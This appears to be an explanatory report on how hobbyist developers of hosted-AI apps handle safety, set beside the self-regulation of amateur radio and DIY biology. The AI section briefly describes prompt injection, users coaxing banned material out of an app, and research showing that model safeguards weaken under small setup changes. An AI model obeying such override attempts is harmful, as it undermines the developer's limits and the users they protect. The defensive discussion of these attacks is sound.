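# How hobbyists and small developers handle safety when they build on hosted AI models

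## What a hosted model leaves for its small developers to do

A hosted model is an AI model that a company, called the provider, runs on its computers and rents to others over the internet. The provider sets the terms of use. The best-known providers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most people use these models through the providers' own apps, such as ChatGPT, but outside developers can also build on them through an API (application programming interface). The developer's program sends a request, the model returns an answer, and the provider charges for the amount of text sent in each direction.

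The builders range from banks to teenagers. The small developers among them are hobbyists who make a bot for their friends, lone developers with an app to sell, and firms of a few people with no safety or legal staff. End users use what these developers build and may not know whose model is answering them. Policy writers often have another word for people who build on hosted models. *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, an early 2024 report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, uses "developer" for a company that builds models and "deployer" for anyone who puts one into a product.

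The provider of a hosted model does part of the safety work and leaves the rest to the developers who build on it. A large company can assign its share to a specialist team, but small developers either skip theirs or do it in their spare time.

### How many there are

In the most recent large count, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, told Google's developer conference in May that more than 8.5 million developers were building with the company's models each month. OpenAI counted 4 million in October 2025, but its figure isn't comparable because it included everyone who had ever built with its models. By August 2026 OpenAI was counting businesses instead, and had 2 million, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*.

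None of these counts is broken down by developer size, and a provider may not be able to produce a good breakdown. It can see accounts and traffic, but a quiet account might belong to a student or to a bank's pilot project, one person can hold several accounts, and a firm of a thousand can share one. Developers who come in through a gateway (a service that resells access to other companies' models) may not show up separately at all. Pichai's speech gives a hint about size only for the largest users. Some 375 cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text, in twelve months. Nearly all of the 8.5 million fall below that level, and the figures don't distinguish hobbyists from mid-sized insurers.

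### One request from start to finish

Suppose a parent who can program builds a homework helper for a school science club of thirty children. A child asks it why ice floats.

The message goes to the parent's program before it reaches the provider. The program can check who is asking or limit the question's length, if the parent wrote it to do so. It then adds the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which the end user normally does not see. Here the parent might tell the model to stick to science, give hints before answers and write for twelve-year-olds. The program sends the message and system prompt through the API, along with a secret key that identifies the account to charge.

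The provider may run an automatic check on the request before the model replies or refuses. If the developer has connected the model to tools, the model can specify an action. The developer's program usually carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. This cycle can repeat. A model with tools is called an agent because it can act (send mail, run code, post online) as well as answer. It acts with whatever permissions the developer gave it.

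The next safeguard, if there is one, is a moderation filter, a separate classifier that checks text or images for prohibited content before or after the model answers. OpenAI offers one for free, but it runs only when the developer requests it, and it doesn't block anything. The model "still generates normally", and the developer gets back scores for categories such as violence, sexual content and self-harm. The developer has to program what happens when a score is high. The scores arrive only once the whole reply is finished, so if the program shows the reply word by word as it is generated, a child will have read it before the scores arrive. Sometimes the check returns an error instead of scores, so the parent also has to decide whether the helper should still reply when that happens.

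Google divides safety work with developers a little differently. Its Gemini API has some built-in content filtering, and developers can adjust the settings, according to Google's 2024 guidance.

Copies of the conversation remain after the child gets the reply. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include the questions and answers, for up to 30 days by default and longer where the law requires it. It does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the launch event, the company announced a service in September 2026 called Private Intelligence, which does safety review without storing the content. All of this applies only to the provider's copy, and the parent's program may well keep another that no provider setting will delete.

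### What the provider has already done

A small developer who does nothing about safety still gets considerable protection from the provider, which has trained the model to refuse many harmful requests and also monitors accounts. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk, and when an account repeatedly crosses the high thresholds, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the account's access to the model. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI says it also tests its own models, the versions that customers have retrained on their own data, and the tool that lets a model operate a computer.

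This is more than the Center for American Progress found in early 2024, when it complained of "almost nonexistent safety requirements" for outsiders using the API. Part of its argument still holds, though. Training a model to refuse addresses what the model writes but not how somebody uses it, such as in an app that never tells people they are talking to a machine.

The account monitoring is also limited. Risky biology and chemistry is the activity for which OpenAI says it currently restricts individual end users. It can single out an end user only if the developer labels each request with a safety identifier, a stable code for the person asking. Without that code, OpenAI can act only on the account, so it would have to block the whole club instead of one child. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them.

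The provider's systems receive text, which seldom shows that the writer is eleven, that the club has one adult in the room, or that the parent keeps every conversation in an unprotected spreadsheet. The developer therefore still has to decide who may use the application, how old they must be, what it stores and which tools it gets. The developer also has to decide what happens when a child types that they want to hurt themselves. Google says that "the onus is on developers to apply these models responsibly" and that they are responsible for knowing their users.

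The provider's safety tests don't fully settle how a model will behave in a developer's application, because the application is, for safety purposes, slightly different from what the provider tested. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that a model's safeguards can weaken when a developer makes small changes to the system prompt, connects the model to a store of documents, or retrains it on harmless data. The team works for Singapore's government technology agency, and when it tested two of the agency's chatbots, they gave notably different responses because their set-ups differed.

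### Four kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is *harmful or wrong content*. The helper might describe a dangerous experiment, or explain density backwards. Providers put much of their effort into preventing harmful content, but a moderation filter has no category for a wrong answer, or for a polite essay that the child was meant to write. Goh and colleagues describe a similar case from business, in which a refund chatbot's kind reply to a message about self-harm may pass every safety classifier even though the company wanted the chatbot to avoid the subject. Whether a reply is acceptable depends on the setting, which the developer chooses.

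*Exposed data* results mostly from how the developer handles information, not from what the model writes. Users' names, questions and occasional confessions accumulate in the developer's own storage, and a careless setting can open them to anyone with the link. The secret API key is also exposed if it ends up in the code of a public web page, where a stranger can copy it and run up charges on the developer's account.

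*Harmful actions by an agent* can happen only once the model has tools. If the parent lets the helper send weekly progress notes, for example, it could email one to the wrong family. OpenAI runs some checks on its own computer-use tool, but the company can't know which families should get which note.

The last kind is *deliberate misuse by end users* of an otherwise sound app. A pupil may try to get banned material out of the helper, or use it as a free chatbot for other things. A common method is prompt injection, which means typing text meant to override the developer's instructions. The risk of misuse depends more on who the users are than on how serious the app is. Google's example is a haiku generator, which could do far less damage than a tool that drafts contracts for a law firm but may attract a much wider audience, and so more hostile or strange input.

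One incident can involve more than one of the four problems. If a pupil talks the helper into mailing out another child's questions, the incident combines deliberate misuse, a harmful action by an agent and exposed data.

### The homework helper, decision by decision

Most of the parent's decisions follow from OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a list of recommendations for anyone who builds on its API. The hours below are rough guesses for someone who can already program.

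| What the parent has to decide | Rough cost | What happens at first if the parent skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the provider's usage policy (its rules on what people may build) allows an app for children | An hour of reading | Nothing |
| Who can get in, and how they log in | An evening; free if the children already have school accounts | The helper works, for strangers as well |
| What the system prompt tells the model | An hour, then small repairs for weeks | The helper gives full answers instead of hints, and a teacher may notice |
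| Whether to run a moderation filter, and what a flag sets off | Free to use; two or three hours of coding | Nothing |
| Whether to send a safety identifier for each child | Under an hour once log-in exists | Nothing |
| What to store, for how long, and who may read it | An evening, including automatic deletion | Nothing |
| Which tools the model gets | Nothing, if the answer is none | The helper only answers questions |
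| Who hears about a child in distress, and how fast | A talk with the club's leader, then someone's attention for as long as the helper runs | Nothing |
| How much to test with hostile and odd questions | Two evenings, and again after each change of model | Nothing |
| How children and parents report a bad answer | Half an hour to set up an address; then someone has to read the mail | No complaints arrive |

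Money is hardly an obstacle. In May 2026 OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens for GPT-5.2, according to SQ Magazine. If thirty children each ask twenty questions a week, and each request carries 1,500 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, the input costs about $1.60 a week. Replies cost more per token. If they cost eight times as much as input, as they do for the model's "pro" version, replies of 300 tokens would bring the weekly bill to about $4. The safety steps add almost nothing to that bill, but they take up the developer's evenings.

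One person working in the evenings can do only limited testing. Goh and colleagues put together 1,600 basic test prompts for the Singapore chatbots, and made another 33,600 harder ones by wrapping the basic prompts in known tricks. At thirty seconds per reply, the parent would need more than thirteen hours to read the replies to the basic set and about 280 hours for the harder set. Another model can mark the replies, as one did for the Singapore team, but the team advises checking its marking against human judgement. They also suggest that organisations start with a small set of tests and add to it over time, which is realistic for a club, where the parent might manage fifty questions.

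Distress is the hardest row in the table because code alone can't handle it. OpenAI's moderation filter has a category for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, so the program can detect such a message from a child within seconds. But a flag logged at ten on a Sunday night doesn't help the child unless someone sees it and responds. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, which deals mainly with sexual abuse and exploitation, tells developers to write down who reviews reports and how urgent cases are escalated, and to train their reviewers, support teams and on-call staff. This is sensible advice for distress too, though in the science club the parent fills all of those roles.

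A child would be better protected using ChatGPT itself. OpenAI has added parental controls and protections for teenagers to its own app, but the homework helper does not inherit the controls because they are part of the app. In 2026 OpenAI published teen-safety policies that outside developers can adapt for their own filters. It said that they "do not reflect the full extent" of what it uses internally, and it urged developers to combine them with monitoring and careful product design, which the same parent would still have to do.

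Very little in the right-hand column forces a developer to stop and deal with it. A mistyped API key or an expired payment card halts the helper at once, but if the parent leaves out the filter, the identifiers, the deletion rule and the plan for a child in distress, neither they nor the children will see any difference on the first afternoon, and perhaps not all year. If one pupil keeps pushing the helper towards dangerous chemistry, OpenAI sends its warning by email. A parent who signed up with an address they seldom check may see no sign of trouble until about a week later, when the helper stops working for all thirty children.

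## Amateur radio: licences, peer pressure and volunteer monitors since 1912

Amateur radio hobbyists, usually called hams, use their own transmitters to talk to one another by voice, Morse code or keyboard. They work alone and in their spare time, but because stations share frequencies, one careless ham can drown out a ship's distress call or a fire crew's messages, even from a long way off.

Hams in the United States have a reputation for regulating themselves by setting rules for one another, listening for breaches and correcting offenders. Their national association, the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), called the hobby "largely self-regulating" in a 2017 briefing that asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio stations, for more enforcement. Hollingsworth, Mileshosky and colleagues (2018) reprinted the briefing in *ARRL Official Observer Program Study Committee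 Final Report and Recommendations*, their plan to rescue the League's failing corps of volunteer observers.

### On the air without a licence

Until December 1912, anyone in the United States could build and use a transmitter. White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* follows the hobby through the magazines of the time, which printed plans simple enough for children. By 1904, two Boston eighth-graders had a set that reached eight miles. Amateurs, wireless companies and the Navy soon crowded the airwaves in the industrial north-east. Many amateurs used crude spark transmitters, which spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies, so an operator could disrupt a stranger's message without knowing it.

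Some amateurs interfered with naval radio on purpose. In 1907 the authorities had no legal means of stopping an amateur who was jamming the Washington Navy Yard. In 1909 *Electrician and Mechanic* reported that Boston amateurs had answered the Navy's complaints with "Who ever heard of the navy, anyway?" The *Christian Science Monitor* reported a more serious charge that year, that amateurs had sent fake messages about a wreck. Other amateurs relayed the Navy's messages when its own stations broke down.

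Chicago had an estimated 800 or more amateur stations in 1910, and their operators tried to keep order themselves. One of their rules was "Don't interfere with commercial stations, or one day you will miss your antennae." Amateurs had no licences that could be revoked, so the rule relied on a threat of sabotage. In January 1910 the Wireless Association of America, a free national club founded by the magazine *Modern Electrics*, claimed 3,000 members and was rallying them against a bill to license amateurs.

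Better equipment might have solved part of the problem without any law. H. LaVerne Twining argued in a 1909 textbook that the interference showed a need for sharper tuning, and that driving amateurs off the air would solve nothing.

Congress acted after the *Titanic* sank in April 1912. Some of the bills it considered would have banned amateur transmitters. That August it passed the Act to Regulate Radio Communication, which instead required a licence from 13 December and confined most amateurs to a wavelength of 200 metres (1,500 kilohertz), which had a limited range. Hams later told one another that officials had chosen 200 metres to kill the hobby, a story White finds melodramatic. Hugo Gernsback, a publisher and equipment dealer who championed amateurs, claimed credit for the 200-metre idea, and the Commerce Department gave selected amateurs special licences for better wavelengths.

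The law had some effect. In July 1913 a radio inspector toured Newport, Rhode Island, where amateurs had troubled the Navy's station for years, and told the owners of sending stations to shut down until they had licences. Applicants in Brooklyn crowded the Navy Yard's electrical school to write down what they knew about radio. White judges that the rules restricted amateurs but also made them more disciplined and proficient.

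Enforcement was not strict everywhere. In 1916 the Commerce Department published a letter from the president of the Atlanta Radio Club and praised its "spirit of cooperation", although he admitted in it that many Atlanta amateurs were breaking the rules by working above 200 metres. The amateurs took care not to disturb commercial or government stations, as the rule intended, and the regulator seems to have been content with that.

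### The League and its Code

Stations on 200 metres had a short range, so amateurs relayed messages from one to the next. In April 1914 Hiram Percy Maxim persuaded the Radio Club of Hartford, Connecticut, to start a national organisation for this, the American Radio Relay League. The League became independent the next year and launched a magazine, *QST*. The government could still shut down amateur radio, and did so in April 1917, when the United States entered the First World War. Amateurs had known of this risk, and White describes their emergency work, such as helping during the midwestern floods of 1913, as partly a conscious effort to win over the public.

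The Amateur's Code, the League's best-known statement of good conduct, had a similar double purpose. It has appeared at the front of the League's annual handbook since the 1920s, and it describes the amateur as gentlemanly, loyal, progressive, friendly, balanced and patriotic. *The Rich History of Ham Radio Culture*, an MIT Press Reader excerpt from a book by the historian of technology Kristen Haring, points out that a "gentlemanly" ham was one who kept the promises the League had made on his behalf to officials and the public. The League was a lobby as well as a club, and it needed members who would not embarrass it. Newspapers often reprinted the six adjectives as if they were a neutral description of hams. Haring counts the Code a success as public relations, but that does not show whether it changed how hams behaved on the air.

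Peer pressure also took more direct forms. Handbooks taught manners as well as circuits, and clubs guided newcomers. One manual warned readers that anything they did, good or bad, would reflect on all hams. A California club used its newsletter to expose an operator it suspected of using false credentials, after a member's postcard to him came back marked "addressee unknown". Hams scolded one another over the air and occasionally reported someone to the government. When the FCC caught a notorious unlicensed operator in 1941, the League chided its members for not having found him first.

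Myron Premus, a ham in the Buffalo area in the early 1950s, belonged to a faction that wanted Morse code off parts of the band. When he heard poor operating, he called the offender a "louse", a "jerk" or a "hollow head". Another ham reported him, and the FCC considered whether to renew his licence. It found that he had wilfully interfered with Morse operators, though it accepted that other people's bad operating had provoked him. His defenders complained that the band was full of "dopes" and said, "We cannot take away their licenses." Hams could impose no penalty stronger than name-calling by themselves, and Premus was breaking the rules while he tried to police others.

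In Haring's account, much of the praise for peer pressure comes from the hobby's own press. *CQ*, a ham radio magazine, called the approval of other amateurs a very strong element in making people obey the rules. Its writers had reason to think well of their readers and to want regulators to think well of them too.

The examination was a firmer barrier. The FCC, which Congress created in 1934, tested applicants on electronics, radio law, and sending and receiving Morse. Higher grades of licence brought more privileges, and when the FCC extended that scheme in the late 1960s, people wrote to *CQ* to complain of its "snob appeal". The FCC dropped Morse from the basic licence in 1991. Volunteers now give the examinations and maintain the questions. In February 2026 a committee of volunteer examiners withdrew three questions, according to ARRL's *Recent News*. The FCC still grants the licence,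 and under an order of 3 December 2026 it is raising the application fee from $35 to $45, according to ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026).

### From a bad signal to the FCC

The federal rules leave a good deal to hams' judgement. Where no specific rule applies, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards* (2023) requires each station to "be operated in accordance with good engineering and good amateur practice". The section doesn't define good amateur practice. Hams work it out in handbooks, clubs and arguments on the air, and the regulation gives their customs some legal weight. It also forbids wilful interference and requires operators to cooperate in choosing channels, since no station has a frequency to itself.

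In 2021 an operator in White Pine, Tennessee, transmitted on 7.137 megahertz, which their General licence, the middle of the three current grades, did not cover. Any amateur in range with a receiver could have heard the transmission. Operators have to announce their call signs, the letters and numbers that the FCC assigns with each licence, and the FCC's public records link each call sign to a name and postal address. A volunteer who hears a fault can therefore save a recording, note the date, time, frequency and call sign, and look up who is responsible.

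The next step is an advisory notice, which is an attempt to settle the matter informally. If the operator corrects the fault, the matter can end there. According to ARRL's *September 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021), the White Pine operator received one of these notices.

If the operator carries on, the volunteers prepare what they call a patterned report. They listen for a month or more, log when each violation starts and stops, and may use direction-finding equipment to trace the signal to a house. They are not allowed to approach the suspect. League staff check the report and decide whether to send it to the FCC. Laura Smith, then the FCC's lawyer for amateur enforcement, told the League in 2016 that the agency could do nothing about single lapses. She also ruled out complaints of interference during contest weekends.

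The FCC can respond with a warning letter, a proposed fine or proceedings to revoke the licence. ARRL's *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes a Texas licensee who got a final notice that ARRL was referring him for revocation or the loss of his voice privileges.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, in a case about telephone companies, that an FCC fine is not binding by itself. A person who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins, and has the right to a fresh jury trial in that suit. Until then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the unpaid fine accrues no interest and the FCC cannot hold it against the person in its other proceedings. But hams still need the FCC to renew their licences to stay on the air legally, which gives the agency some leverage that a fine alone does not.

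The FCC leaves some disputes to the hams, such as interference between repeaters, the relay stations that extend the range of small radios. Smith told the League that the FCC would not act in these cases and that the hams who coordinate repeaters would have to resolve them. She also didn't want volunteers to monitor for profanity, because the rules on it were changing.

### Why the League retired its observers

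For most of the League's history, the volunteers who listened for faults were called Official Observers. A section manager, one of the League's local officers, appointed each observer, who had to pass a self-paced test. Observers listened for hum, distorted audio, drifting signals and transmissions outside the amateur bands, and mailed a postcard to the station at fault. ARRL's *Amateur Auxiliary* explains that the card was advice from a fellow amateur and had no legal authority. The League trained observers to stay out of disputes over what a rule meant. In 1982 Congress passed a law that let the FCC use amateur volunteers to detect improper transmissions, pass on information and issue advisory notices, but gave the volunteers no power to punish.

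In March 2017 the League had 744 Official Observers, about one for every thousand licensed hams. Only about a quarter had met their monthly reporting duty over the three months before January 2017. Hollingsworth and colleagues called the corps inactive and "demoralized" because the FCC was unable to follow up on its work. For many years the agency had not used observers' material directly as evidence. At best, its agents used the logs to predict when an offender would be on the air.

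Meanwhile, the FCC was losing its field agents. Thirteen senior engineers retired from its field staff between January and mid-June 2016. That October, Smith told the League that eleven more field offices would close in January 2017, with the loss of 33 staff. She said she would be the only person at the agency assigned to amateur enforcement, and that the remaining offices would put public safety first.

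The replacement grew out of talks between Smith and the League. She said that fewer than 500 volunteers were needed. In July 2018 the League's board adopted the committee's plan for a smaller corps of up to 250 Volunteer Monitors, with no more than five in each section. According to ARRL (2018), the FCC had requested the change after closing regional offices and cutting field staff. Headquarters would choose the monitors and eventually send all notices.

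The monitors are anonymous because some hams had harassed or retaliated against observers who reported them. Most of the observers' coordinators the committee interviewed wanted volunteers to be able to work without giving their names. Under the old system, a ham might get a postcard from a colleague a few towns away. A notice from headquarters with a number on it is much less like peer pressure, though it may carry more authority, as the committee hoped.

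The League and the FCC signed a memorandum of understanding in 2019. Under the final draft, from 2018, the FCC would consider monitors' reports and help with training, but kept "sole and absolute discretion" over how it used the reports. Either party could leave at any time, and neither could sue the other for failing to perform. Volunteers could not claim to act for the FCC, and notices had to follow an FCC-approved format.

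ARRL closed the observer programme on 30 September 2019, after more than 85 years. No observer automatically became a volunteer monitor. Applicants had to be ARRL members with at least three years' experience as licensed operators and no history of FCC enforcement action, and had to complete training and at least one interview. Monitors serve three-year terms, and ARRL can dismiss them. The places have since filled, according to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*, and the FCC gives priority to the cases the monitors develop.

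Monitors also send Good Operator notices as praise, and Smith had asked for more of them. ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program Recognizes Good Operators* reports that recipients in 2020 included a 14-year-old in Wyoming and the operator of a Pennsylvania repeater who ran an on-air meeting about COVID-19. Two other hams received notices in 2021 for regularly helping people adjust their transmitters.

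### What the monitors hear

According to the programme's monthly reports, monitors logged 4,891 hours of listening in May 2020 and referred two cases to the FCC. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists 4,439 hours of monitoring and 11 advisory notices issued by the coordinator, or about one notice for every 400 hours. In July 2021 monitors logged 5,746 hours, a record at the time.

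These figures don't give a rate of compliance, because monitors pursue clear and repeated violations but leave many others alone, and two monitors may be listening to the same conversation. The figures also don't show a recent trend. The League publishes monthly reports in *QST*, but its web page for 2026 has a summary for January and marks the other months as pending.

The notices suggest that many violations are mistakes. In January 2021, operators in five towns had gone outside the limits of their licence class. ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) lists advisories sent after a March contest to 21 operators in 14 states for the same violation. They had been talking to two stations near 7.125 megahertz, the lower limit for voice. The type of voice signal they used extends below the frequency on the dial, so a ham who tunes just above the limit can still transmit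 below it. A reminder is probably enough for most people who do that.

The FCC's own recent cases are of a different kind:

- In September 2025 it issued a notice to a licensed ham in Florida, alleging unauthorised transmissions and a refusal to let agents inspect the station. The case appears in ARRL's *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions and Denial of Inspection* (2025).
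- It warned a Pittsburgh ham over interference with an ambulance dispatch channel. Agents had traced the signal to his home in July 2025, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Warns Pittsburgh Amateur Radio Operator for 911 Interference* (2026). The complaint came from the county's emergency service.
- It upheld a $34,000 fine, the largest it had proposed of its kind, against an Idaho ham who broke into Forest Service communications during a fire in 2021. The fine is the subject of This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Upholds Forfeiture Order Against Amateur Licensee* (2026).
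- It proposed a $24,000 fine for a Californian accused of playing recordings over a regular on-air meeting of hams and not giving his call sign. This Week in Amateur Radio's *Ham Operator Faces Fine for Disruptions to WARFA Net* (2026) covers that case.

All four men held amateur licences, so the examination had not prevented the alleged conduct. At least two of the cases involved emergency services, where a polite notice and a month of listening would have been a poor response.

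### Citizens Band

Citizens Band (CB) radio users had equipment roughly similar to that of amateurs but did not have to take an examination. In 1958 the FCC opened the service on frequencies near 27 megahertz for short-range personal and business use. A buyer filled in a form and paid a fee. After the oil crisis of 1973, truck drivers used CB to find fuel and to warn one another of speed traps under the new national 55-mile-an-hour limit, and millions of motorists joined them.

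Compliance was poor. The rules required call signs, but users preferred nicknames, called handles, that inspectors couldn't look up. Many never applied for a licence. Some added illegal amplifiers to be heard over the noise, which made it worse for everyone else. The FCC fell so far behind on applications that it let buyers fill in a temporary permit and start talking immediately.

In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to stop issuing individual CB licences, in the same act that gave amateur volunteers their role in enforcement. The agency stopped the following year. CB still had rules on power and equipment, but users no longer had individual licences that the FCC could revoke. By 2016 the FCC had little interest in pursuing individual users of illegal equipment around 27 megahertz. Smith told the League that the agency would not conduct investigations at truck stops and wanted to go after manufacturers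 and importers.

Hams have long treated CB as a cautionary tale, but they were never neutral about it. Haring notes that in the late 1960s a *CQ* editor was already sneering at CB users' "mundane and lackluster phrases". CB users did organise themselves to some extent. Volunteers monitored channel 9 for emergency calls, and truckers settled on channel 19 by custom.

Comparing CB with amateur radio can't isolate the effect of the examination, because the two services differed in too many other ways. CB grew from a modest service to more than ten million licences within a few years. Many of its users were in moving vehicles and wanted a tool for the road more than a hobby with clubs and a handbook. An examination would have kept most of them out. The smaller group who passed might have behaved much like hams, but there would have been no CB boom to compare with amateur radio.

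The General Mobile Radio Service, which families and small groups use, requires a licence and a call sign but no examination. In August 2026 the FCC cited a licensee in Georgia for linking nearly two dozen repeaters over the internet, which ties up channels that more than 300,000 licensees share. According to ARRL's *FCC Cites GMRS Licensee for Illegal Linked Repeater Network* (2026), he also held an amateur licence, and linking repeaters is legal on the amateur bands. He had therefore passed an examination, but for a service with different rules.

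### How much hams do for themselves

The FCC doesn't supervise some 730,000 hams from day to day, and for much of the past decade it has had very few staff to do so. When hams follow the rules, they must mostly do so with no official listening. Habit, clubs, the prospect of a rebuke and the licensing exam probably explain much of this compliance. The exam, which volunteers now also run, introduces people to the rules before they first transmit.

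But the volunteers' methods depend on the state. To send an advisory notice they need an address, which comes from the licence. It also helps if the recipient believes the FCC might act on the next notice.

The 1990s are the closest thing to a test of what happens when that belief fades. Hams still had their licences, clubs and Code, but by 1998 the FCC had almost stopped enforcing the amateur rules. According to the League's 2017 briefing, malicious interference "grew exponentially" until the agency put one visible official in charge and publicised the cases. The League gave no counts, and it was lobbying for more enforcement at the time. Hollingsworth, who chaired the committee that reprinted the briefing, had himself held the FCC's amateur enforcement post. Even so, the claim is more credible because it is an awkward admission for a community proud of regulating itself to make to its regulator,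 and the collapse in observers' reporting two decades later also supports it.

The League believed that hams need little enforcement, as long as it is quick and visible. It told the FCC that a very few offenders were beyond the control of the League or "any reasonable approaches by their fellow licensees". If they went unpunished, others might copy them. This seems about right for people who have a licence and want to keep it.

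Peer pressure is least effective against someone without a licence. In early 2026 somebody in Los Angeles was interfering with amateur operators on 146.415 megahertz, and several licensed operators complained to the FCC. Agents traced the signal to a house in Bell, California, on 4 and 6 March. The FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026), dated 28 May, ordered the occupant to stop immediately, gave him ten days to reply and warned him of fines, seizure of his equipment and prison.

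## DIY biology: codes of ethics, community laboratories and suppliers since 2008

DIY biology is the practice of experimenting with living things outside universities, companies and government laboratories. Its practitioners work in garages, kitchens and shared community laboratories. They have made glowing yeast, tested the fish in sushi and tried to produce cheap insulin.

The movement formed around DIYbio.org, a website and mailing list that Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started in 2008. Ikemoto (2017) writes in *DIY Bio* that many of the movement's early figures came from synthetic biology, the professional field that applies engineering methods to living things, or from iGEM, a student competition in that field. Genspace, the first community laboratory, opened in New York in 2010. BioCurious raised $35,319 from 239 online backers to set up in Silicon Valley. Members of these laboratories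 share equipment that few of them could afford alone.

Bobe and Cowell founded DIYbio.org before many people had taken up the hobby, partly to help create good practice as older technical hobbies had done, according to the organisation's page *Safety*.

Outsiders feared that an amateur might release a dangerous organism by mistake or make one on purpose. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* ran a headline about "biohackers" discovering "their inner Frankenstein". Eric Harness, in charge of safety at BioCurious, told KQED, a California broadcaster, that people seemed to think he and his colleagues didn't care about safety.

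Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) published the first survey of the movement in *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*. The Wilson Center, the Washington think tank behind it, concluded that DIY biologists were "far more innocuous" than the news suggested. Ikemoto puts the number of respondents at 305. Most had a degree, and only 8% worked exclusively at home. Pieter (2013), in a post to the movement's mailing list titled *Report on Myths and Realities of DIYBio*, gives 359 respondents. He noted that most were North American and that over 40% worked with genetically modified organisms, a share he expected to differ in Europe. According to Vice's *For the most part DIY biologists are not working on creating pandemics*, 43% accepted some form of government regulation.

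The survey relied on self-reports, and anyone doing something alarming alone at home was unlikely to fill it in. Even so, Eireiner's *Make your own laboratory* (2025) cites a 2021 survey that found similar levels of education, with 76% of respondents holding or studying for a degree in the natural sciences. Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* claims that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training, but its figure of nearly 30,000 people in the United States includes "enthusiasts" and "followers", many of whom may never have done an experiment.

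### The two codes of 2011

DIYbio.org held two congresses in 2011 to draft a code of ethics. In May, delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics. In July, members of six North American groups, including Genspace and BioCurious, met in San Francisco. The organisation's *Codes* page describes the aim as a framework for a "vibrant, productive and safe" community.

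The North American code has seven principles and the European code has ten, each with a sentence or less of explanation. Five principles appear in both: transparency, safety, open access, education and peaceful purposes. In both codes, the safety principle reads, in full, "Adopt safe practices."

The North Americans added respect for the environment and a principle encouraging tinkering because it "leads to insight". The Europeans added modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), listening to other people's concerns, respect for living systems, responsibility and accountability. They also wrote that biotechnology "must" be used only for peaceful purposes, while the North Americans wrote "should". Only the European code makes people accountable for upholding it, but it doesn't name anyone they must answer to or set a penalty.

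According to DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics*, neither draft has been formally revised since 2011. Both therefore predate the cheap kits for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that made it much easier to alter DNA at home.

Jefferson (2013) wrote in *The role of codes of conduct in the amateur biology community* that she thought amateurs had been more willing to discuss these questions than professional scientists typically were. She acknowledged the common objection that "hacker ethics" had not kept malicious software out of computing, but she feared that strict limits would drive an open community underground.

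In 2019 an international meeting of community biologists adopted another document, with twelve principles written as questions. One was "How will we hold each other accountable?", which the 2011 codes had also left open.

### What a community laboratory can refuse

The organisers of a shared laboratory have more power than people who write codes of ethics, because they control who can enter and use the equipment. At BioCurious, someone who wants to put a jellyfish gene into yeast must first attend a safety orientation, even if they have a doctorate. They must take their protocol to the laboratory's Safety Group and declare every reagent before bringing it in. If the organism isn't on an approved list, a committee can approve, change or reject the experiment. The modified yeast has to stay in the building. Members may not take human samples or inject anyone with anything.

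BioCurious works at biosafety level 1, which it compares to a high-school biology laboratory. Most community laboratories have the same limit, but at least one, in Berkeley, allows level 2 work, which involves organisms that pose a moderate hazard. In December 2011, Genspace recruited outside advisers from universities, government and industry to answer safety questions and review some projects, according to The Scientist's *DIYbio low risk high potential*.

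These rules apply only to people who want to use a laboratory. Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow (2019), in *Regulating genetic biohacking*, expected some of the good practice to spread to home experiments, since many people who experiment at home also belong to a community laboratory. They thought the rules had much less influence on people whose main interest was experimenting on humans, or who lived far from any laboratory.

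### Advice from professionals

People working alone could turn to Ask a Biosafety Expert, a free service that DIYbio.org launched in January 2013 with money from the Wilson Center and the Sloan Foundation. According to the service's guide, *How It Works*, DIY biologists submitted questions online, anonymously if they wished, to a committee of volunteer experts. Some of the experts drafted replies to the questions they selected, and the service published the approved answers. The volunteers included university biosafety officers, according to DIYbio.org's history of the service, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*.

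The volunteers often knew little about the questioner's workspace, which made some questions hard to answer. The service ran for several years. Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman (2023) report in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* that it closed because of the cost of liability insurance, and that DIYbio.org had more or less stopped operating by 2018.

A group of community biosafety leaders published a much fuller guide in 2020, the *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, which is about 250 pages long. It grew partly out of a three-day training camp in 2019, funded by a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The handbook recommends that each laboratory appoint a person to screen projects, a committee to help, and outside experts for difficult cases. It is mainly for community laboratories but includes advice for people working at home. It gives no specific safety advice on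 CRISPR, on the grounds that federal agencies had not published any guidelines on it.

### The FBI and the suppliers

FBI agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008, suspecting that they held dangerous chemicals. From 2009 the bureau instead sent observers to meetings and laboratories. In 2010 Bobe joked that 30% of the people on the DIYbio mailing list were spammers and the other 70% were law-enforcement officials. The FBI paid for DIY biologists to attend a safety meeting in 2012 and has sponsored iGEM. Some laboratories tell agents about their events and experiments. Zettler and colleagues recommend this kind of contact to other agencies, but the movement's best-known period of self-regulation therefore took place under FBI observation.

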